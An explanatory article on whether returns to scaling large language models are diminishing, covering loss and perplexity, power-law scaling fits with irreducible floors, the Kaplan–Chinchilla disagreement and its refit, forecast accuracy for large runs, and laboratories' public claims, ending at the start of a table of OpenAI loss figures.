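# Whether returns to scaling large language models are diminishing, and how to read loss curves and benchmark gains

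## What "diminishing returns" means when loss follows a power law

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time. A token is a short word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark. Developers train such a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text. The result is the base model. Post-training covers everything after that, including reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for outputs that score well, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says roughly that pretraining gives the model its knowledge and post-training lets the model access it.

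Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. Inference compute is what the finished model uses when it answers, and it can grow too, through longer reasoning or repeated attempts. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that pretraining takes about two operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the network) to process each token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Pretraining compute is therefore roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which by this estimate took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

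Models have improved as developers raised all of these quantities, but since 2024 many people have said that the improvement is flattening. In November 2024 the economist Scott Sumner, in Econlib's *the importance of diminishing returns*, quoted a Bloomberg report that three leading AI companies were getting less and less from their expensive new models. Sumner found this unsurprising, because someone who has absorbed ten good economics books and then reads a hundred more does not end up knowing ten times as much economics, and perhaps not even twice as much. Whether the same is true of language models depends on what counts as a return, and the most exact candidate is the loss.

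### Computing a loss by hand

The loss is the average negative log probability that a model gives to the true next token of held-out text, meaning text kept out of its training. A lower loss means better predictions. Raschka illustrates it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". With each word treated as one token and invented probabilities, a model might give "really" 0.05 after "I", "like" 0.20 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.02 after "I really like". The negative natural logs are 3.00, 1.61 and 3.91, and their average, 2.84, is the loss. Researchers also call it cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here about 17, which means the model's average uncertainty equals that of an even choice among 17 tokens. A model that gave "chocolate" 0.04 instead would have a loss of 2.61 and a perplexity just under 14.

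In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes pretraining as training a compressor, because predicting text well and compressing it well are the same skill. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits to store a token of probability p. With the first model above, the three predicted words would take about 12.3 bits.

Two companies' per-token losses aren't directly comparable if their models split text into tokens differently. Suppose another model cuts "chocolate" into two tokens, giving the first a probability of 0.02 and the second, having seen the first, 0.99. It predicts the sentence no better than before, but the total loss is now averaged over four tokens instead of three, so the loss per token drops from 2.84 to 2.13. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, makes this objection to naive comparisons of OpenAI with Anthropic,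 whose models use many more tokens per word. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes removes the problem, since both versions of the chocolate sentence then come to 0.56 bits per byte.

The loss also describes only pretraining. It does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, so a product can get much better while its base model's loss stays the same.

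### A power law with a floor

When researchers train many models of different sizes and plot loss against training compute, a simple formula fits well:

L(C) = E + k·C^(−a)

L(C) is the loss of a model trained with compute C, assuming a compute-optimal split between model size and data, meaning the one that gives the lowest loss for that budget. E is the irreducible loss, or floor. The second term is the reducible loss, which more compute can still remove. The constant k is the reducible loss when C equals one unit, and the scaling exponent a determines how fast the reducible loss shrinks as C grows. Multiplying C by ten always multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−a), whatever the starting value of C. This property makes the second term a power law, and a fitted formula of this kind is called a scaling law.

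Kaplan and colleagues (2020) used a bare power law with no E, though they remarked that performance had to flatten before loss reached zero. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) added E as an estimate of the text's entropy, meaning how unpredictable the text inherently is. If 2 percent of the people who write "I really like" go on to write "chocolate", then 0.02 is the correct probability and no model, however large, can improve on it. The reducible loss estimates how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. As *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) sets out, the loss is exactly the sum of the entropy and this divergence, and the entropy is the loss of the best possible predictor.

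Researchers cannot tell from a single loss figure how much of the loss is irreducible (E) and how much is due to the model's errors. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that the loss on an individual word does not show how much comes from the word being hard to guess and how much from the model guessing badly. Finding out would require asking people how they would have continued the sentence. In practice, researchers estimate E by fitting a curve to the losses and extrapolating to the value it seems to approach.

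Suppose the floor is 1.80, the reducible loss starts at 0.40, and the exponent for compute is 0.18. These values are realistic. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted earlier training runs and found a floor of 1.82, with exponents for model size and data that together imply about 0.18 for compute. With an exponent of 0.18, each tenfold increase in compute leaves 10^(−0.18), or 66 percent, of the reducible loss.

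| Compute, relative to the start | Reducible loss | Total loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 2.20 | | 9.0 |
| 10 | 0.264 | 2.06 | 0.136 | 7.9 |
| 100 | 0.175 | 1.97 | 0.090 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.115 | 1.92 | 0.059 | 6.8 |

Each tenfold increase in total compute brings a reduction in loss about a third smaller than the one before, even though the power law holds exactly throughout.

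### The same law on different axes

On linear axes, these points form a curve that falls steeply, bends sharply and then runs almost flat. The first tenfold increase takes up less than 1 percent of the plot's width and brings nearly half of the improvement, while the last takes up 90 percent of the width and brings a fifth. The bend does not mark any particular amount of compute, although it makes the technology look as if it has nearly stopped improving. It appears near the left edge of whatever range is plotted. A second plot, running from a thousand times the starting compute to a million times, would have exactly the same shape once its vertical axis was stretched to fit.

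On logarithmic axes, equal distances represent equal ratios, and a bare power law becomes a straight line with slope −a. Loss curves are usually plotted this way, which can make the returns to scaling look better than they are. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) objects that the well-known charts from 2020 have axes clipped and rescaled so that each line runs from one corner to the other, and readers therefore can't see whether a law is steep or very shallow.

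Adding a floor to the formula makes the line curve even on log axes. Its slope at any point is the exponent multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. In the example, the slope falls from 0.033 at the start (0.18 × 0.40 / 2.20) to 0.011 after three tenfold increases, and the total loss levels off as it nears 1.80. *The Scaling Paradox* takes a similar bend in the Chinchilla results as a sign that scaling is worse than a power law. That is true for total loss, but a power law plus a floor bends in the same way, so the bend alone is not evidence that the reducible part has stopped following its power law.

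Subtracting E first makes the log plot a straight line again, with a slope of −0.18 throughout. A real departure from the power law would show up on this plot, but it is also the easiest of the three to distort. Henighan and colleagues warn that log axes magnify small deviations. An error of 0.01 is half a percent of a total loss of 1.92 but almost 9 percent of the 0.115 left after subtraction. The plot also requires knowing E. If an analyst of the example subtracted 1.75 instead of 1.80, successive tenfold increases would seem to leave 70, 71 and then 74 percent of the reducible loss, and the power law would appear to be failing when it still held. Subtracting 1.85 would give 61, 58 and 52 percent, and improvement would appear to accelerate.

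Errors of that size are quite possible. Henighan and colleagues could not estimate a meaningful floor for language, even with the largest models of 2020. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at 1.69, while Besiroglu and colleagues, working from a reconstruction of the same runs, got 1.82. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) used a working floor of 0.593 bits per byte, extrapolated from publicly released models, and its best achieved loss was 0.638. That leaves about 0.044 to gain. If the true floor were just 0.02 lower, the possible gain would be nearly 50% larger.

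Some charts plot loss against date instead of compute. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plot OpenAI's published losses this way and find that they fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and have fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A date axis would be equivalent to a log-compute axis if compute grew by the same factor every year and nothing else changed. But training methods and data also change, so a bend in such a chart, up or down, does not test the power law. Raschka welcomed the data but wished for a version with training FLOP on the x-axis.

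### Four claims under one phrase

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI scaling, replied to Sumner's post in the comments: "The returns have always diminished, right from the start." People in the field had measured the diminishing in detail and were using the measurements to design their models. In a one-sentence note, *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, Gwern proposes keeping the phrase for results worse than the known power laws extrapolate to. That seems right as a rule about what counts as news for the law, but people who use the phrase may be making any of four claims:

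1. Each tenfold increase in compute buys less loss than the one before, by the amount the law gives.
2. Loss comes out worse than the law predicted.
3. Loss falls as predicted, but a given fall is worth less in capability.
4. The inputs (compute, data, money) can no longer grow.

The evidence for the first claim is the fitted law itself, and the only open question is how steeply returns diminish. *The Scaling Paradox* uses the exponent of 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues found for compute, which means that halving the loss takes twenty doublings of compute, a factor of about a million. The arithmetic is correct, but halving the total loss is an odd target. In the worked example, no amount of compute could halve a total loss of 2.20, because 1.10 is below the floor. Halving the reducible part takes 47 times as much compute, which is still a large increase. The exponent of 0.050 is so small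 partly because it comes from a formula with no floor, which counts the unpredictability of text as the model's error. An older forecast by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used "diminishing returns" in the same sense for a practical task. It projected that the pass rate of AI-written programs would rise from about 65 percent to 75 percent as the computing budget went from $10 million to $100 million, and only to about 80 percent at $1 billion. By the time CSET published those figures, the record pass rates already exceeded them, because users had found better ways to apply existing models.

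Detecting a shortfall against the power law requires a prediction. A developer fits the formula on small runs, records the loss it predicts for a large one, then trains the large model and compares the results, keeping the test text, the tokens and the training method the same. In the example, the formula predicts a loss of 1.92 for a thousandfold increase in compute. If the measured loss were 1.97, which a hundredfold increase should have reached, nine tenths of the compute would have produced no improvement. A small miss in loss can therefore mean a large waste of money, and it can't be detected just by seeing that a curve "looks flat" on a chart.

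To test whether equal falls in loss still bring equal improvements on tasks, one has to plot capability against loss rather than compute. Gwern's comment lists two ways this relationship could fail: models might predict text as well as expected while their scores on hard benchmarks stagnate, or the scores might rise without users caring. Some evidence points the other way. Henighan and colleagues took models trained to generate images and trained them further to classify images. Classification kept improving smoothly with model size even where the generative loss was levelling off towards its floor, and they concluded that the last few bits of loss may carry a good deal of meaning. Language models may not behave the same way.

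The same gain in accuracy can also matter more as models improve. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues this for tasks with many steps. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and errors are independent, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9 percent, it has the same chance of completing 693, though its score on a test of single steps would rise by less than one percentage point. The assumption of independence is too optimistic. In the paper's experiments, accuracy per step fell as a task went on, partly because models make more mistakes when they can see their own earlier errors. Larger models still completed significantly more steps, even where small ones were nearly perfect on a single step, and letting the models reason before answering reduced the effect of earlier errors.

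The claim about inputs is about supply, which can be tracked by how fast training compute and spending grow and how much usable text remains. A shortage of inputs can easily be mistaken for a failure of scaling. Gwern noted that earlier generations of GPT models had each used about a hundred times more compute than the last, and that if a new one used only ten times more, a subtle improvement would be no surprise. In the worked example, a hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.225 and a tenfold increase lowers it by 0.136.

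Loss can also reach a real plateau when one input runs out. Hoffmann and colleagues write the loss as a floor, called the irreducible loss, plus two terms, one that shrinks as parameters increase and one that shrinks as training tokens increase. If the data is fixed at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the values from Besiroglu and colleagues give a data term of 0.075, however large the model becomes. The loss then can't fall below about 1.89, although the irreducible loss is 1.82. On a chart of loss against compute, this plateau would look just like an approach to the irreducible loss, but training on more text would lower the loss again. Telling the two apart requires training runs that vary model size and data separately.

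## Controlled training runs: how well the loss curve holds

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* defines a scaling law as an estimate of an expensive model's loss, made by training cheaper models, usually with fewer parameters and fewer training tokens. Researchers first choose a recipe: an architecture, a mixture of text, and rules for settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each training step. They then use it to train a series of models, varying only the number of parameters, the number of tokens, or both. They fit a formula to the resulting losses and test its forecast against a larger run, because a formula can match the small runs closely and still miss the large one.

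The usual way of fitting the curve comes from Hoffmann and colleagues. A program starts from a grid of guesses for the constants in the formula, adjusts each guess until the predictions stop getting closer to the measured losses, and keeps the best result. It scores the misfit with a function that penalizes large misses less than squared error does, so a few odd runs have less influence on the curve. Mistakes in fitting have changed published conclusions.

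### Two experiments, two ways to spend compute

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They found that loss fell according to three power laws, none of which included a minimum loss. The exponent was 0.076 for parameters when only model size was limiting, 0.095 for tokens when only data was limiting, and 0.050 for compute when it was divided optimally between model size and data. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplied the loss by 0.95. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The trends held over eight orders of magnitude in compute and showed no sign of weakening at the upper end.

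The same experiments produced a rule for dividing additional compute between model size and data. The best number of parameters grew as compute to the power 0.73, so a hundredfold increase in compute called for about 29 times the parameters but only 3.5 times the tokens. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens, and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow equally, tenfold each for a hundredfold increase in compute. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

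Both groups found that loss falls smoothly with scale. But a developer who followed the first rule got a worse model for the same money than the second would have given. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Gopher and GPT-3 were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, while the Chinchilla rule of thumb is about 20. Results from models like those would have made scaling look less effective than it could be.

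The survey repeats an older explanation for the disagreement, that Kaplan and colleagues extrapolated from early stages of training, before their models had converged. Later work found that much of the disagreement resulted from how they counted parameters. They had left out the embedding table, which stores a row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, because models of different depths then fell on a single line. But in a tiny network, the table is most of the model. By their formulas, the network with 2 layers and a width of 128 has about 0.4 million parameters without embeddings and 7 million with them. The one with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 has 1.32 billion without embeddings and 1.54 billion with them. The larger network is therefore about 3,400 times the size of the smaller one when embeddings are left out, but only about 220 times when they are included. Leaving them out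 makes the best model size appear to grow much faster with compute than it does.

Pearce and Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), showed that this is nearly enough to explain the gap. They assumed that Chinchilla's law was correct, used it to simulate 20 models in the size range of the 2020 experiments, and counted parameters without embeddings. Fitting a power law to the simulated runs gave an exponent close to 0.73. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, in *Skaling* (2026), credit Porian and colleagues with identifying other contributions from the compute of the network's last layer, the ramp-up of the learning rate and the tuning of the optimizer. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the Chinchilla analysis in several ways and found that its advice on splitting compute held up.

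### The refit, and an exponent for compute

Chinchilla had a problem of its own. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to find the best split, and only one of them fitted the full formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss floor. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20 and the other two methods agreed with that. Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the color of its dot to within about 0.01. Their refit implies about 20 tokens per parameter.

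They also traced the error to the original program, which averaged the misfit over all runs instead of adding it up. The smaller numbers made the optimizer stop too early. One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors confirmed this. The paper had also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which shifts the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The published confidence interval for the split, 0.454 to 0.455, was an early clue, because such precision would have required some 600,000 training runs.

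With the refitted values one can work out how fast loss falls with compute. Since compute is about 6ND, raising N by 1 percent at a fixed budget means lowering D by 1 percent. The change reduces the parameter term by α percent of itself and increases the data term by β percent of itself. At the best split the two effects cancel:

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

So the two terms stay in a fixed proportion as the budget grows, which means that N^α and D^β grow in step. Combining this with ND ∝ C gives N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)). Substituting either into its own term shows that the whole reducible loss shrinks as

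C^(−αβ/(α+β))

The refit has α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, so the exponent for compute is 0.178. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.178), or about 49, times the compute, made up of 7.3 times the parameters and 6.7 times the tokens. (The slightly lower figure of 47 given earlier came from rounding the exponent to 0.18.)

| | Kaplan and colleagues | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
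|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | none | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Exponent for parameters | 0.076 | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| Exponent for tokens | 0.095 | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Exponent for compute | 0.050 | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Compute needed to halve the loss above the floor | about 1,000,000 times | 88 times | 49 times |

The last two columns describe largely the same training runs. Repairing the fit alone nearly halved the apparent price of progress.

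### Forecasting large runs

The best-known forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the run started, without using any partial results from that run. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. The report describes the prediction as highly accurate but gives no figure for the error.

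Marin, a project that trains language models in public, has reported its forecast error for a smaller jump in compute. Its Delphi suite is a series of models trained with one recipe, starting at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. According to the model card for Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the team registered a forecast for the largest run in advance, using 1/300 of the compute that run would take. That run trained a 25-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens with a budget of 10²³ FLOP, and its final loss came within 0.2 percent of the forecast.

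Such percentages are easier to judge when converted into compute. For a model of that size and data, the formula from Besiroglu and colleagues gives a loss of 2.04, of which 0.22 is reducible. A 0.2 percent error in predicting that loss is equivalent to misjudging the compute by about 11 percent, a 1 percent error to misjudging it by a factor of about 1.7, and a 5 percent error by a factor of at least 8. The conversion is rough, because the irreducible loss differs between training recipes and test texts, but it shows that 0.2 percent is a very good result and 5 percent a poor one.

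*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports a successful extrapolation over a shorter range of compute. Its training recipe enlarges the network during training, and its scaling law was fitted to runs of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. The loss of a model that grew from 5 billion to 7.4 billion parameters, trained with eight times the compute of the largest run in the fit, matched the extrapolated curve.

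Marin's next large run has followed its forecast less closely. The model has about 535 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion of them for each token. In *Meta Models*, Li and Liu (2026) compared Marin's official scaling law, extrapolated from four smaller runs, with the losses Marin published during training. Over 14 checkpoints, the law's average error was 0.058. Li and Liu's own forecast, made by a general-purpose prediction model given the first 3.84 percent of the run, had an error of 0.022. When they gave that model only the four smaller runs, its error was 0.079. These results suggest that four small runs predict a large one only roughly, but the scoring stopped at 14.6 percent of training, so it doesn't show how well the law predicts the final loss.

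### Curves that fit equally well and then diverge

Even when a forecast from small runs succeeds, other curves may have fit those runs just as well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of runs, fitted the Chinchilla formula to each in the standard way, and then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. They extended these curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set. Depending on the set, the curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146.

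Part of this disagreement comes from imperfect fitting. Mlodozeniec and Frei developed a search that discards regions of possible constants that provably can't contain the best fit. Using it, they found that the standard procedure had left the misfit between 2 and 180 percent above its minimum. Better fitting does not remove the problem, because on synthetic data, two curves that both came within 1 percent of the smallest possible misfit still differed by a factor of 75 in compute.

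This happens because the constants can compensate for one another. Over a limited range, a low floor with a slow decline looks almost the same as a high floor with a fast one. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that the error from an uncertain exponent grows in proportion to the logarithm of the extrapolation distance, and that having to estimate the floor adds to the uncertainty. One of the four sets, by Held and colleagues, is apparently the Delphi data, the runs from which Marin made its accurate forecast. Marin's choice of formula and fitting method must have contributed to that success, which nobody could have been sure of from the small runs alone.

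How much the formula matters can be seen in the work of Videau and colleagues, at Meta. The Chinchilla formula adds a parameter term to a data term, which implies that extra parameters are worth the same however much data a model has. Videau and colleagues estimated the slopes of the loss surface directly and found that this is false: raising both together helps more than the separate effects would suggest. They therefore raised the sum of the two terms to a power k, to be fitted along with the other constants:

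L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1, the new formula reduces to the Chinchilla formula. The comparison used two large grids of runs, one of 404 models and one of 134, and held back the runs with the most parameters and the most data to test the predictions. On the larger grid, the Chinchilla formula's predictions for runs far outside the fitted range were off by 2.5 percent on average, and the new formula's were barely better at 2.3 percent. On the smaller grid, the errors were 5.2 percent for the Chinchilla formula and 0.7 percent for the new one. Inside the fitted range, the Chinchilla formula had fit both grids well, accounting for more than 99 percent of the variation in loss.

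The additive formula's errors also went in both directions, too high in some corners of the grid and too low in others, so they are evidence against the formula and not signs of a plateau. The formula was least accurate at fairly conventional ratios of tokens to parameters, where developers are most likely to work. When Videau and colleagues used the low-compute runs on the larger grid to predict the highest-compute ones, it missed by 3.5 percent on average at those ratios. Their own formula missed by 0.9 percent, and an ordinary power law with a floor, fitted separately at each ratio, missed by 0.8 percent.

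Other departures involve the power law itself. In 2023 *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* proposed curves that join several power laws smoothly, so the line bends from one slope to another on log axes. These curves fit a wide range of tasks, including some whose scores rise faster and faster before they level off, which a single power law can't reproduce. But if the slope changes beyond the largest run, researchers can't locate the change from the data they have, and a single power law will fit those data well.

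### Does halving the loss take a thousand times the resources?

Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, accept that loss keeps falling as models grow, but argue that it falls so slowly that the energy needed makes further scaling unsustainable. They put the exponents of language models between 0.05 and 0.10. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.1, halving the loss takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the resources. They compare this with numerical methods for solving equations. A typical grid method has an exponent of 2, so halving its error takes 1.4 times as many grid points. Even Monte Carlo sampling, which is known for being slow, has an exponent of 0.5 and needs only four times as many samples.

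Critics reply that exponents this small come from formulas without a floor, and that one should subtract the irreducible loss first. Succi and colleagues call the floor a "pedestal" and argue that it makes no difference. They compute a running exponent, the slope of total loss on log axes, which equals the underlying exponent multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. With an underlying exponent of 1/3 and a floor of only 1 percent of the starting loss, the floor makes up half of the remaining loss by the time N reaches about a million, and the running exponent has fallen to 1/6. Modern models are far larger than that, so in practice total loss falls slowly whether or not the formula has a floor.

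The algebra is correct, but it doesn't support the argument. As a model approaches the best possible predictor, the reducible share of the loss and the running exponent both go to zero. We would therefore see a tiny running exponent whether scaling had almost reached that limit or was failing. The comparison with numerical methods also supports the critics. A grid method's error is its distance from the true solution, and the equivalent for a language model is the distance between its probabilities and the true ones, which is the reducible loss.

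By that measure, a thousandfold increase in compute achieves a good deal more. With the exponent of 0.178 from the Chinchilla refit, 1,024 times the compute would leave 29 percent of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes 49 times the compute. The exponent of 1/3 that Succi and colleagues use for Chinchilla would overstate the gains if applied to compute, because it describes parameters or tokens separately. Halving the reducible loss at that rate takes eight times as many of each, and so about 64 times the compute. An exponent of 0.178 is still well below that of Monte Carlo sampling, so the complaint about slow convergence still holds in a weaker form.

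The reply also depends on knowing the floor, and Videau and colleagues show how uncertain that can be. On their smaller grid, the Chinchilla formula gives a floor of 1.75 and a compute exponent of about 0.16. Their own formula, which extrapolates better on this grid, gives a floor of 1.14 and an exponent of about 0.10. Halving the reducible loss would take roughly 70 times the compute under the first formula and 700 times under the second, although the second leaves much more loss to halve. They warn against reading their low floors literally, since none of the runs was large enough for the loss to level off. On the original Chinchilla measurements the two formulas nearly agree, so the figure of 49 is more reliable for those runs than as a general constant.

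The exponent can also change with the training recipe. In the experiments with growing networks, the new recipe had a better exponent than the ordinary one, so its advantage widened with scale. It reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.6 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1.8 at the size of the test run. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* extrapolates this to 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP, but no run of that size has yet tested the forecast. Whether scaling at any of these exponents is sustainable also depends on what lower loss is worth and how quickly compute becomes cheaper, which scaling experiments don't measure.

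### Flattening inside a single run

All the curves so far compare finished models, but loss can also be plotted after each step of a single model's training. It drops steeply at first, and then the decline slows abruptly. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) call this loss deceleration in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*. They trained models of 14 million to 472 million parameters and also examined two larger public ones, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. On log axes, every model's loss followed a nearly straight line until somewhere around step 4,000 to 6,000, and then a much shallower one.

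If the turn comes at step t_d with the loss at L_d, the loss at a later step T is roughly

L_d × (t_d/T)^r

where r is the slope after the turn. This simple expression usually came within 1 percent of the true final loss. Larger models did better in two ways. Their turn came at a lower loss, 2.64 for OLMo-7B against 4.05 for the smallest model, and their later slope was steeper, 0.053 against 0.013. After the turn, doubling the number of steps lowered the smallest model's loss by just under 1 percent and OLMo-7B's by 3.6 percent.

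Mircea and colleagues trace the slowdown to conflict between training examples, which they call "zero-sum learning". Each update improves the predictions for some tokens and worsens them for others, and they measured how much of this movement cancels out. If half the tokens improve by 1.0 and the other half worsen by 0.9, about 95 percent of the movement cancels out. During deceleration the cancelled share rose from roughly 50 to 95 percent, which cuts the net improvement tenfold. The individual changes also got smaller, but only by a factor of 1.5, so the conflict accounts for most of the slowdown. They suggest that better training methods might reduce it without making the model larger.

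So a flattening training curve is no evidence that scaling has stopped working. The 14-million-parameter model had almost stopped improving at a loss of 3.88, while OLMo-7B slowed in a similar way but reached 2.03. To tell whether returns to scale are falling short, one has to compare the final losses of many training runs with a prediction.

### What the experiments leave open

A fitted law describes one recipe, one kind of data and one range of scale. Delphi extends the tested range by a factor of 300 and the GPT-4 forecast by at least 10,000, but each tests only one large run, and neither shows whether the law holds at 100 times that scale. Most of these laws also assume that every token is new to the model. That assumption fails when developers run short of text and repeat it. The Chinchilla formula can't represent the overfitting that may result, because it always predicts a lower loss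 for a larger model trained on the same amount of data.

Loss forecasts also don't show what a model will be able to do. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a subset of programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, but found that some abilities remained hard to forecast. On the hindsight neglect task, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. In the Delphi suite, Marin found that accuracy on standard benchmarks stays near chance below about 10²¹ FLOP, even though the probabilities the models assign to correct answers improve smoothly. Accuracy alone would therefore hide the benefit of extra compute for those smaller models.

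## What the laboratories reported, and what their own loss curves show

Most of the public experiments described so far used much smaller models than the ones people have in mind when they say that progress is flattening. Until November 2026, the evidence about those larger models was mostly statements from anonymous employees and from executives who had products to sell.

### Orion, GPT-4.5 and Gemini 3

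Three news stories in one week of November 2024 started the argument. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some OpenAI researchers thought Orion was better at language but not reliably better at tasks such as coding. Bloomberg's report, which Sumner quoted, said that a new version of Google's Gemini had fallen short of internal hopes, and that Anthropic's unreleased Claude 3.5 Opus beat the older Opus on evaluations, but by less than it should have given its size and cost. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued, and that the age of scaling had given way to an age of "wonder and discovery".

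The denials came the same week. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted "there is no wall". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that scaling had continued despite repeated arguments that it would stop. He expected it to keep going, but admitted that nobody had a theoretical explanation for it.

None of these people reported a loss value. The employees knew what their companies had expected of the new models, but the stories didn't include those expectations, so readers couldn't tell whether Orion had missed a forecast or had improved too little to justify its cost. The stories may also have shared sources. Altman and Amodei were raising billions of dollars on the premise that larger models would be better, and Sutskever's new company depended on finding a different approach.

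The two sides also contradicted each other less than the headlines suggested. Bloomberg's sources were describing how much a larger pretraining run had improved capability. Altman's statement could cover everything a laboratory does, including its work on reasoning models. Two months earlier, OpenAI had released a preview of o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.

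OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Developers paid $75 per million tokens of input and $150 per million tokens of output, against $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o, the company's standard model at the time. Altman called GPT-4.5 giant and expensive, and warned that it wouldn't crush benchmarks. On the competition mathematics problems of AIME 2024, OpenAI reported scores of 9.3 percent for GPT-4o, 36.7 percent for GPT-4.5 and 87.3 percent for o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model. For judging pretraining, the right comparison is between GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, because o3-mini had also gone through reasoning training. Many commentators nevertheless concluded that pretraining had reached its limit, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service that July.

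The model's name had also implied a modest step. The notes *GPT 4.5* quote an OpenAI discussion of the model in which a speaker confirmed the pattern Gwern had described, a roughly hundredfold increase for each whole GPT number. Half a step is then roughly a tenfold increase, which would bring only a subtle improvement even if the power law held. A speaker in the same discussion said that OpenAI could predict test loss, and that lower loss meant greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". OpenAI could therefore forecast the loss of a run like this without knowing what customers would notice.

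A year after the Orion stories, Google reported the opposite. When Gemini 3 came out in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind credited improvements in both pretraining and post-training. He wrote that the jump from Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen, with "no walls in sight". Google published no loss figure with this claim. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, provides an outside check on the product. The research group Epoch AI scored Gemini 3 Pro at 153.06, above the previous record of 150.29 for GPT-5 Pro. The index doesn't separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, so it supports only part of what Vinyals wrote.

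Doubts persisted after Gemini 3. Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) convenes a panel of experts about every five years, and in its November 2026 report the panel sees limits to scaling. The panel has less at stake than a laboratory, but it relies largely on what laboratories choose to publish. OpenAI first published its loss figures that same month.

### OpenAI's loss figures

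OpenAI had been collecting better evidence than this. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the GPT-4.5 team distrusted public benchmarks because training data often includes the questions or close variants of them. The team relied instead on loss on OpenAI's own held-out code, the measure the company had used for its GPT-4 forecast. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published this kind of loss for OpenAI's base models to support a proposal that developers pace their work by common limits on this loss. He acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood.

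*OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), on the German site KIberblick, gives approximate loss values and the abilities that Pachocki associates with them. The third column below converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct next tokens.

| Base model | Loss per token | Probability of the correct token | Abilities that came with it |
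|---|---|---|---|
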